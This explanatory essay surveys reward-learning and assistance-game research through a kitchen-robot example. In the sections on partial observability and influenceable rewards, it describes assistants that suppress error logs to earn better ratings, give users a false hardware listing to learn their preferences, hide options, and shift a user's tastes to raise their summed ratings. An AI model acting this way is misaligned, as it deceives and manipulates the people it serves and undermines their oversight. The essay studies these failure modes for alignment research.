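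$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the players would have to match the best pair. Their efficient algorithms approach the 63% benchmark, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1-1/e$.

Suppose the owner has three gestures and is in one of many moods each morning. The robot can serve many breakfasts, each of which suits only some moods. A fixed code links one breakfast to each gesture, and each morning she makes the gesture for a breakfast that suits her, if there is one. The best code uses the three breakfasts that together suit her on the most mornings. Choosing them is a *maximum coverage* problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1-1/e$ of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient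 algorithm that beat this fraction in assistance games, even those where gesturing carries no penalty, would also beat it in maximum coverage.

The same example shows why 63% is achievable. Adding a breakfast to the code helps only on mornings that the others don't already cover, so a breakfast helps less the later it is added. Problems with such diminishing returns are called *submodular* and have good approximate solutions, the simplest of which is to repeatedly add the breakfast that covers the most uncovered mornings. With $k$ gestures, each addition closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After $k$ additions, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

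The paper's algorithm is more elaborate because it has to choose a code before it knows which moods will occur. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible codes, adjusts the weights after each round, and converts the result to a single code. It uses the same random numbers for every conversion, so the code changes no more often than necessary.

The human runs this algorithm, while the assistant keeps a separate learner for each gesture. Each learner tries out breakfasts and tracks which ones earn the most reward. The assistant needs no model of the human, so it doesn't have to decide whether she is literal or pedagogic.

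The guarantee requires that her moods do not depend on earlier rounds. Because the two players choose their policies separately, an adversary who watched them and picked each mood could always pick one they were likely to miscommunicate. With three gestures and at least four moods, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that such an adversary can make the players lose a quarter of a point per round, out of a maximum of one, however long they play. The guarantee therefore does not apply to an owner whose tastes change in response to the breakfasts she is given.

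## What happens when the robot is wrong about how the human makes mistakes?

To learn from a human's answers, a robot has to assume how often she makes mistakes and what kind. Her mistakes only slow its learning if the assumption is right, but asking her can be worse than guessing if it is wrong.

Suppose the kitchen robot again starts out 60% sure that its owner wants tea. She answers correctly only 55% of the time, her mistakes are independent, and the robot knows all this. Each time she says "tea", the odds that she wants tea are multiplied by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. To become 90% sure, the robot needs to hear "tea" nine more times than "coffee", which takes 90 questions on average if she does want tea. If she were 90% reliable, one "tea" would be enough. A robot with the right model of her mistakes can work this out in advance and decide not to ask.

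Suppose the robot thinks she is 90% reliable when she is really 55% reliable. It expects a question to raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.9, so it asks, serves whatever she names, and earns 0.55. It would have earned 0.6 by serving tea without asking. If it instead thinks she is 55% reliable when she is really 90% reliable, it doesn't ask, so it misses a gain of 0.3 but still earns 0.6.

If her mistakes are independent, further questions eventually correct the overconfident robot, because evidence for the right answer accumulates. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so asking again can make the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose she wants tea but is half asleep and repeats whichever drink the robot lists first, which is always coffee. The robot treats every "coffee" as independent evidence favoring coffee 9 to 1, so three of them raise its belief in coffee from 0.4 to about 0.998.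 If it knew about her habit, it would ignore these answers.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the mistake

The robot could try to learn how the human makes mistakes by watching her, but this is difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. But a robot that attributes the delay to random error can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

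Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which includes all the person's skills and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, at least one planner turns that reward function into that policy. One example is the planner that produces the same policy for every reward function.

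Every planner also has an opposite, which does with each reward what the original would do with its negative:

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R), \quad\text{so}\quad (-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

If the owner makes tea every morning, she may be a perfect planner who loves tea, or a perfect anti-planner who hates tea and always does what is worst for her. Both descriptions predict every cup she makes. Asking her doesn't help, because answering is also behaviour, and the anti-planner would say "tea" too. Similarly, if the choice is between tea and coffee, a tea-lover who answers correctly 90% of the time and a coffee-lover who answers correctly 10% of the time both say "tea" 90% of the time. The earlier calculations ruled out the coffee-lover only by assuming that $q$, the chance of a correct answer, was at least one half.

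Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and some absurd explanations need almost nothing more. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that she values each action she takes purely for its own sake. The anti-planner is barely more complicated than the planner, since it adds only two minus signs.

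An explanation that most people would accept needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are probably longer than absurd ones. The rest of the argument also requires a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be the shortest.

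People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. A robot also needs some of these assumptions.

### Which assumptions are enough?

Shah and colleagues tested a few methods, all of which assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the anti-planner, who is just as consistent, so each method also assumed either that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

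The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, two overvalued the near future, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their actions with random noise. A neural network learned the simulated person's way of planning from thousands of examples, and the researchers then searched for the reward that best explained the behaviour. They scored each inference method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

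| How the robot models the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes that she is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns her planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns her planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learns her planner with neither of these aids | 2.6% |

The last row shows what the theorem means in practice. Either extra assumption was enough to make learning work, and learning with either one did better on average than using a fixed model.

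Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the person planned perfectly, an exact method recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that knew some rewards. In their full results, the exact method also did better for the other five kinds of people without random noise. But it averaged only 72% across all twelve kinds, because it failed almost completely with two of the noisy ones. So imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning only if people's errors are purely systematic.

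*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this obstacle by training a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. On the same grid tasks, it came close to the maximum for every kind of person. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it inferred the reward from gestures in which an arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

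This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the known rewards supply the missing assumption. They are also the method's most demanding requirement. The pick-and-place network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. In a version with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the result from 78% to 2%. The method also requires the person to behave as the people in the training data did. Researchers can give volunteers a game with known scores, but they still have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

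### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No human model will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If people can choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any observed behaviour there is a possible person who differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount but leads the robot to infer a reward parameter whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

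The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot saw. Suppose that when the owner wants coffee, she has a 1% chance of filling the kettle almost exactly to a certain mark. The robot's model puts this chance at 0.01%, which is the correct figure for when she wants tea. The model still describes her very well overall, but if she fills the kettle to that mark, the robot misses evidence that favours coffee over tea by 100 to 1.

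Such people are contrived, and Hong and colleagues also give a condition that excludes them. The logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downward as the reward parameter changes, by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla attractive again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

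The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameter $\tilde\theta$ and the true one $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the robot's model $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she encounters. If the model is nearly right, the inferred reward must also be nearly right.

Hong and colleagues tested this with real behaviour by having ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's flights, using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the program itself. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the model was closer to the program.

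However, the bound limits how large the error can be without guaranteeing that every improvement in the model reduces it. The bound is therefore consistent with Milli and Dragan's finding that a model which predicted people better could lead the robot to worse conclusions. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate their condition.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger mismatches in *Human irrationality* and found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the robot has the right model. If a robot knows that its owner always names the wrong drink, it learns as much from her answer as it would if she always named the right one. Random error can also help. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea picks it every time, however slight her preference. A Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta = 1$ picks it 62% of the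 time if tea is worth 0.5 more to her and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more, so over many choices the robot can estimate the strength of her preference from how often she errs.

In one of their simulations, a driver had one of four reward functions, so a robot could learn at most 2 bits by identifying the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, which taught the robot almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, which gave the robot about 1 bit. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried could be more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a tendency to weigh losses differently from gains.

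This advantage disappears if the robot wrongly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. Its belief can then become less accurate than its prior. On one grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The robot concludes that the small reward is almost as valuable as the larger one. The robot usually did much better than with the Boltzmann formula when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength, or when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

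These results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues, whose bound allows large errors when the model is far from the truth. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite Skalse and Abate's result that, with unlimited data, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the right policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. The owner who is right 55% of the time meets this condition, but the sleepy owner who wants tea and keeps saying "coffee" does not.

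### Options she never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

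They analyse such errors with *reward-rational choice*, a framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan that treats every kind of feedback as a choice. It has two parts, a *choice set* $C$ of everything the person could have done and a *grounding function* $\psi$ that translates each choice $c$ into robot behaviour $\xi$. The probability of a choice is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}.$$

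In a comparison, $C$ contains the two options offered. In a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have taken. The sum in the denominator runs over all of $C$, so an option the person never considered still affects what the robot infers. Suppose the owner makes coffee because the tea is hidden behind the flour. If the robot assumes that $\beta = 2$ and that she could see both, its belief in tea drops from 0.6 to 0.17. If it knew that coffee was her only option, its belief would not change.

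Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths through four grids containing lava and a goal, with six pairs of choice sets for each type of error on each grid. Regret is how much less reward the robot gets than one that knew the person's real options, and it is negative when the error helps. The "best option" is the best in either the person's real choice set or the robot's version of it.

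| Could she choose the best option? | The robot's mistake about her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors did no harm. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two choice sets turns one error into the other. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. For example, if all her paths are long and cross lava, she takes the least bad one. If the robot assumes that all the alternatives were shorter and safer, it concludes that she prefers long paths through lava.

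Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming too many options rather than too few. That avoids the error in the last row, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly included a pack the shopper hadn't seen. A direct question is safer because the robot sets out the options itself, although the shopper may still overlook one.

### Rewards the robot never considered

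The robot's list of possible rewards may also be missing the true one, as when the owner wants hot chocolate and the list includes only coffee and tea. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), using a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's possible rewards don't include distance from people, but the push also moves the arm nearer the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay low.

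Their remedy uses the effort behind each push. If she had wanted the arm closer to the table, she would have pushed it straight down. A sideways push is a wasteful way to lower it, which suggests that she wanted something else. The robot calculates the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with her actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

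where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. An efficient push gives a high $\hat\beta$, and the robot learns from it as usual. A low $\hat\beta$ means that none of the robot's hypotheses explains the push well, so the robot changes its belief very little.

Bobu and colleagues first had twelve people correct the arm as it carried a cup, and used these pushes to learn which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect from relevant and irrelevant corrections. They then tested the method with twelve participants, who corrected the cup's height or its angle. The cautious version came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two did equally well when it had the feature.

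The drawback of this caution is that the robot doesn't learn what she wanted. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), acknowledges this limit. In that paper, a person tries to keep a coffee mug upright while the robot considers only its distance from the table. The method prevents most of the unintended learning, but the robot still doesn't learn to hold the mug level.

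The same idea works for spoken answers, within limits. If the owner wants hot chocolate and says "coffee" five times and "tea" five times, a robot that assumes she is 90% reliable returns to its original belief and notices nothing wrong. If it also estimates her reliability, it can see that these answers are about 165 times as likely from someone answering at random as from someone who is 90% reliable. Inconsistent answers can therefore reveal that the robot's model is wrong, but a consistent mistake can't, because three "coffees" in a row look exactly like the answers of a reliable coffee-lover.

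### Using an outside judge, or other people

To catch consistent mistakes, a robot needs information from another source. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge how likely each human answer is to reflect a known bias. Suspect answers get a low $\beta$, so they have little influence on the learned reward. Because the model judges the answer rather than the question, an answer that avoids the bias a question often triggers still counts fully.

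They tested this on questions covering 29 biases, with simulated human labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training it in the usual way, with the same $\beta$ for every answer, reduced this to 1.8%, while using a separate $\beta$ for each answer raised it to 67.6%. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better than the usual one, because lowering every answer's weight equally doesn't change which answer the majority favours.

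The judge has to be able to recognise mistakes. Where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but where it did little better than chance, accuracy hardly changed. For some biases its scores were inverted, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. This is a small-scale version of the anti-planner problem, and solving it required outside labels. Horter and colleagues also recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer.

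A robot may also be able to choose whom to ask. Suppose the owner is right 90% of the time but interrupting her reduces the reward by 0.2, while her flatmate guesses her taste correctly 75% of the time and asking him or her reduces it by only 0.02. The net reward is 0.70 for asking the owner and 0.73 for asking the flatmate, so the robot should ask the flatmate. But if the flatmate is actually right only 55% of the time, the net reward is 0.53 and the robot would have done better to guess. It therefore needs a good estimate of each person's reliability. Agreement between them is weak evidence if they share a misconception. The most reliable teacher is also not always the best choice, because random mistakes can reveal how strong a preference is.

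### Mixing kinds of evidence

People may make different mistakes when they speak, demonstrate and correct, so combining these kinds of feedback can expose errors that would be missed with only one. Reward-rational choice makes them straightforward to combine because the robot uses the same formula to update the same belief from every kind of feedback. Even a half-empty tin of tea can count as evidence, because it results from earlier choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this framework to select informative combinations of feedback across several environments.

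The robot must still judge how far to trust each kind of feedback. Suppose the sleepy owner says "coffee" three times and then reaches for the teapot. With $\beta = 2$ for the reach, the robot's belief in coffee falls only from 0.998 to 0.985, because it has counted one habit as three separate pieces of evidence. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback. Separate values would help if the robot learned to discount what she says before breakfast, but to learn this it would need other evidence of what she wanted on those mornings.

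Merker and colleagues go further and allow a separate $\beta$ for each feature of the task in each answer. This can describe someone who judges one feature carefully and overlooks another, but the robot has to know which features she was attending to.

### Helping without working out what she wants

A more radical response is to stop inferring the reward. *AvE* (2020) proposes that an assistant should instead increase the human's *empowerment*, her ability to affect her surroundings through her own actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in locked rooms, where only one agent has a key. That agent has more empowerment, even if it never leaves. In the kitchen, a robot taking this approach would boil the water, put the tea and coffee within reach and let the owner make her own drink.

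Suppose this help is worth only 0.7 to her, whichever drink she wants, because she still has to make the drink herself. That is better than the 0.6 from guessing or the 0.55 from trusting unreliable answers. But if her answers really are 90% reliable, the robot gives up 0.2 by not asking. Because it never acts on her preferences, it avoids mistakes about them but can't do the parts of a job that depend on what she wants.

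*AvE* tested its method with real users and describes this as the first successful use of empowerment to assist people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) later connected empowerment to reward. It shows that maximising the human's empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward, averaged over the goals she might have, if she is Boltzmann-rational, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and some further assumptions hold. So although the assistant never has to infer her goal, the guarantee still depends on a model of how she makes mistakes. Because the guarantee is an average, the reward could also still be low for a particular goal.

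Another drawback is that when several people share a space, giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* suggests. If a robot always keeps the only kettle next to its owner, she has more control over her breakfast, but her flatmate has less.

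## What if the human does not know the reward or cannot see what the robot did?

The sleepy owner who says "coffee" still knows that she wants tea, so the robot could get the right answer by asking her later. If she has never tasted either drink, she has no right answer to give, even later. She may also judge the robot's work from a quick look at the kitchen that misses most of what it did. And if the robot serves her coffee for a month, she may start to want something she didn't want before. Asking can still help in each case, but the robot usually needs to ask something other than "coffee or tea?"

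### Finding out what she likes

In the *assistive multi-armed bandit* of Chan and colleagues, the human starts out knowing no more about the reward than the robot does. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Chan and colleagues put a robot between the person and the options. Each round has three steps:

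1. She asks for an option, going by what she has received so far and how good it was.
2. The robot gives her that option or a different one.
3. She finds out how good it was, but the robot does not.

The aim is to keep *regret* low. Regret is the reward the pair loses by not having the best option in every round. It equals $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$, where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option the robot provides in round $t$.

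If a person already knows her taste and asks for the best option more often than any other, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. No robot can guarantee such a limit for every person who is still learning her taste. For at least some rewards, expected regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the person sees every reward.

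Serving the human's most frequent request can also keep her from learning which drink she prefers. Suppose she always asks for the drink she has liked best on average so far. If her first few cups of tea happen to be bad, she switches to coffee. Once coffee is her most frequent request, the robot treats it as her settled taste and serves nothing else, so she never finds out that tea is usually better.

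Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this trap if the human asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. The robot usually serves her most frequent request but occasionally tries each of the other options. These trials become rarer over time but never stop. She eventually learns the true averages, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

A person who chooses badly alone can also be a better partner than one who chooses well. One example is a person who follows the *win-stay-lose-shift* strategy, asking for the same drink again if the last one was good and a different one if it wasn't. If tea is good on 80% of mornings and coffee on 50%, then alone she switches to coffee after every bad cup of tea, so she drinks tea on only five mornings in seven. She gets a good drink about 71% of the time, and this doesn't improve with experience.

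With a robot, the same habit becomes useful. If she next asks for the drink the robot just served, that cup was good, and if she asks for a different one, it was bad. The robot can therefore tally good and bad cups as if it had tasted them itself. It can then use the best available bandit strategy, and her share of good drinks approaches 80%. A more careful learner, who keeps averages, rarely changes her request after one bad cup, so the robot learns less from her.

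In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, in which every reward was 0 or 1, a win-stay-lose-shift player helped by a trained robot had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. The robot raised the win-stay-lose-shift player's total reward by 3.75, more than it did for any of the four other learning strategies. Chan and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the robot must learn from the human's requests. For example, to find the best of 16 options with at most a 10% chance of error, it needs at least 2.6 bits of information about which one is best.

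These gains depend on the robot having a good model of how the human learns. When the robot assumed that she already knew her taste and made only random mistakes, four of the five kinds of simulated learner did worse than with no robot. Robots trained to help one kind of learner sometimes harmed another.

In another variant, the robot could either choose an option itself or let a simulated person choose. The trained robot first gave her a range of options, then watched her choose for a while, and finally chose the option it estimated to be her favourite. When she already knew her own taste, the robot skipped the first stage.

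The same order makes sense for questions. Before she has tried the drinks, she can only guess when the robot asks "coffee or tea?" Asking "how was that one?" after each cup would give the robot the same information as watching a win-stay-lose-shift player, without requiring her to choose in any particular way. But even if she answers honestly, the robot knows only as much as an ordinary bandit player, so she will still have to drink some bad cups.

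Years after the paper, Chan still thought that people often have to try things to learn what they like, and that robots should take this into account. But Chan worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting, found the win-stay-lose-shift result fairly obvious, and wished the paper had applied its ideas to data from real people. Chan also thought that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the paper, mainly because assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models and complex settings.

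Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant coped with an enormous number of possible goals, which is some evidence against that last judgement. But the human in that game knows what she wants, as do the humans in the 2026 games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues and of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Recent progress has therefore mostly not addressed people who are still learning what they want.

### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

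A person who knows exactly what she wants can still reward the wrong behaviour if she can't see what the robot did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple version of this method, a person compares pairs of trajectories, one algorithm finds the rewards that best explain her choices, and another trains a policy to maximise those rewards.

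The standard method assumes that she sees each trajectory in full. Lang and colleagues suppose instead that she sees only part of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. She is Boltzmann-rational, but she compares the rewards she expects under that belief. If the same events always produce the same view, then with unlimited comparisons the training favours the policy that maximises

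$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is what happened, $O(\tau)$ is what she saw of it, $B$ is her belief about what happened given what she saw, and $G$ is the total reward. The formula measures how good the work looks to her on average.

In one example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. Success earns another 10 and failure loses 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but the person dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 instead of 5. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers and that it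 hid a failure.

| Plan | True average reward | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A failure that she can see brings the total to −4. A hidden failure brings it to −5, but she sees only a log about drivers and rates it −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The assistant therefore gets a better rating for hiding the failure than for showing it. The training picks the third plan unless she is more than 5/6 sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

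More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose she is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, and CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The assistant should install the drivers and stop, for a reward of 1. But she estimates the reward at −4.4 for stopping and −2.5 for trying CUDA openly, and only the second estimate is correct. The training therefore produces an assistant that tries to install CUDA, even though this will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

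Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*. The assistant's work looks better to the person than it would under the best policy, and she overestimates it by more on average. They call the second *overjustification*. She underestimates the work by less than she would under the best policy, but it earns less true reward. They proved that if the same events always produce the same view and training selects a worse policy over a truly optimal one, the worse policy must show at least one of these problems. In another example, an assistant prints a long installation log that the person doesn't want to read, because she might otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

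One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the human can see and what she believes about the rest. In four small simulations, the ordinary method always chose the wrong plan. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table, where the assistant still hid its errors.

More comparisons of the same logs would not have helped, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Her choices therefore determine only an average of the values she places on success with and without suppressed errors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function can greatly overvalue success with suppressed errors and still fit all her choices, as long as it undervalues ordinary success by enough to keep that average the same.

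To separate the two outcomes, the robot would have to describe both in full and ask which she prefers. This relies on the robot describing them honestly. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the person question the robot about anything that affects the reward, but they note that nobody knows how to reliably extract such knowledge from a trained model. They also suggest combining many low-effort judgements of partial views with a few high-effort judgements of everything that happened.

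### Why a helpful robot might still hide things

A robot in an assistance game earns the true reward, so it gains nothing by making bad work look good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

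Emmons and colleagues proved that an optimal robot must sometimes withhold information from the human. They call an action *observation interference* if it leaves the human with less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They distinguish three reasons for a robot to interfere.

A robot may hide some facts to pass on others. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If five are available and two work, a random choice from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, any version she chooses will work.

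This is consistent with the rule that information never has negative value, because the short list is more informative than the full one if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work. Emmons and colleagues proved that if we judge the robot's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference. The robot also never needs to interfere, even in a single action, if it knows nothing that she doesn't or can freely tell her everything it knows. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. Private information also affects whether a robot should let its owner switch it off, as the next section discusses.

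An assistant may also give a user false information to learn what she wants. In the paper's example, a user chooses between two computers for a job, and both have only ordinary processors. The assistant can make one of them appear to have a graphics processor. Her choice then shows which type she prefers, which the assistant needs to know because it will later choose between the two types for her. The right choice now is worth 1 and the right choice later is worth 10. If the assistant starts with no idea what she prefers, the false listing gives an average total of 10.5, compared with 6 for an honest one.

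The assistant uses the false listing as a disguised query to learn which type the user prefers. This is the most troubling of Emmons and colleagues' examples, because a user who takes the listing at face value believes something untrue. If the two could communicate freely, the assistant would have no reason to do this, since she could say which type she prefers. In principle, she could also signal that preference through her choice between the two real computers. Emmons and colleagues think this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code and she would have to ignore which computer she likes better.

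A robot may also withhold information to make a choice easier. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets an average reward of 3.93. With the manual, she almost never makes a mistake when the better setting is worth 7, but she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average reward is 3.86.

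Asking about her preferences would not change this result, because the assistant already knows them. The summary has an advantage because, under the Boltzmann formula, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. This advantage disappears as $\beta$ grows. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading the manual, and including it would strengthen the case for a summary.

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The human saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second for some products and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one.

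A user who sees only a shortened list can't tell which of these motives produced it, or whether the assistant shares her goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they withhold information and let users override this.

### When help changes what she wants

Both the Bayesian robot's immunity to convenient answers and the guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues hold only if the robot does not change what the human wants.

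In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the robot's actions change the reward parameter $\theta$. The transition probability becomes $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, so one action can alter both the world and how the person judges it. Each $\theta$ can also be used to judge the entire course of events, including the times when the person had a different $\theta$.

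Suppose the owner rates each cup of tea at 0.6 and each cup of coffee at 0.3. After seven mornings of coffee, she would rate coffee at 0.9 and tea at 0.2. If the robot serves tea for 30 days, her daily ratings add up to 18. If it serves coffee, they add up to 22.8. A robot that maximises the sum of her ratings will therefore serve coffee and change her taste, even though the month of coffee is worth only 9 by her present taste.

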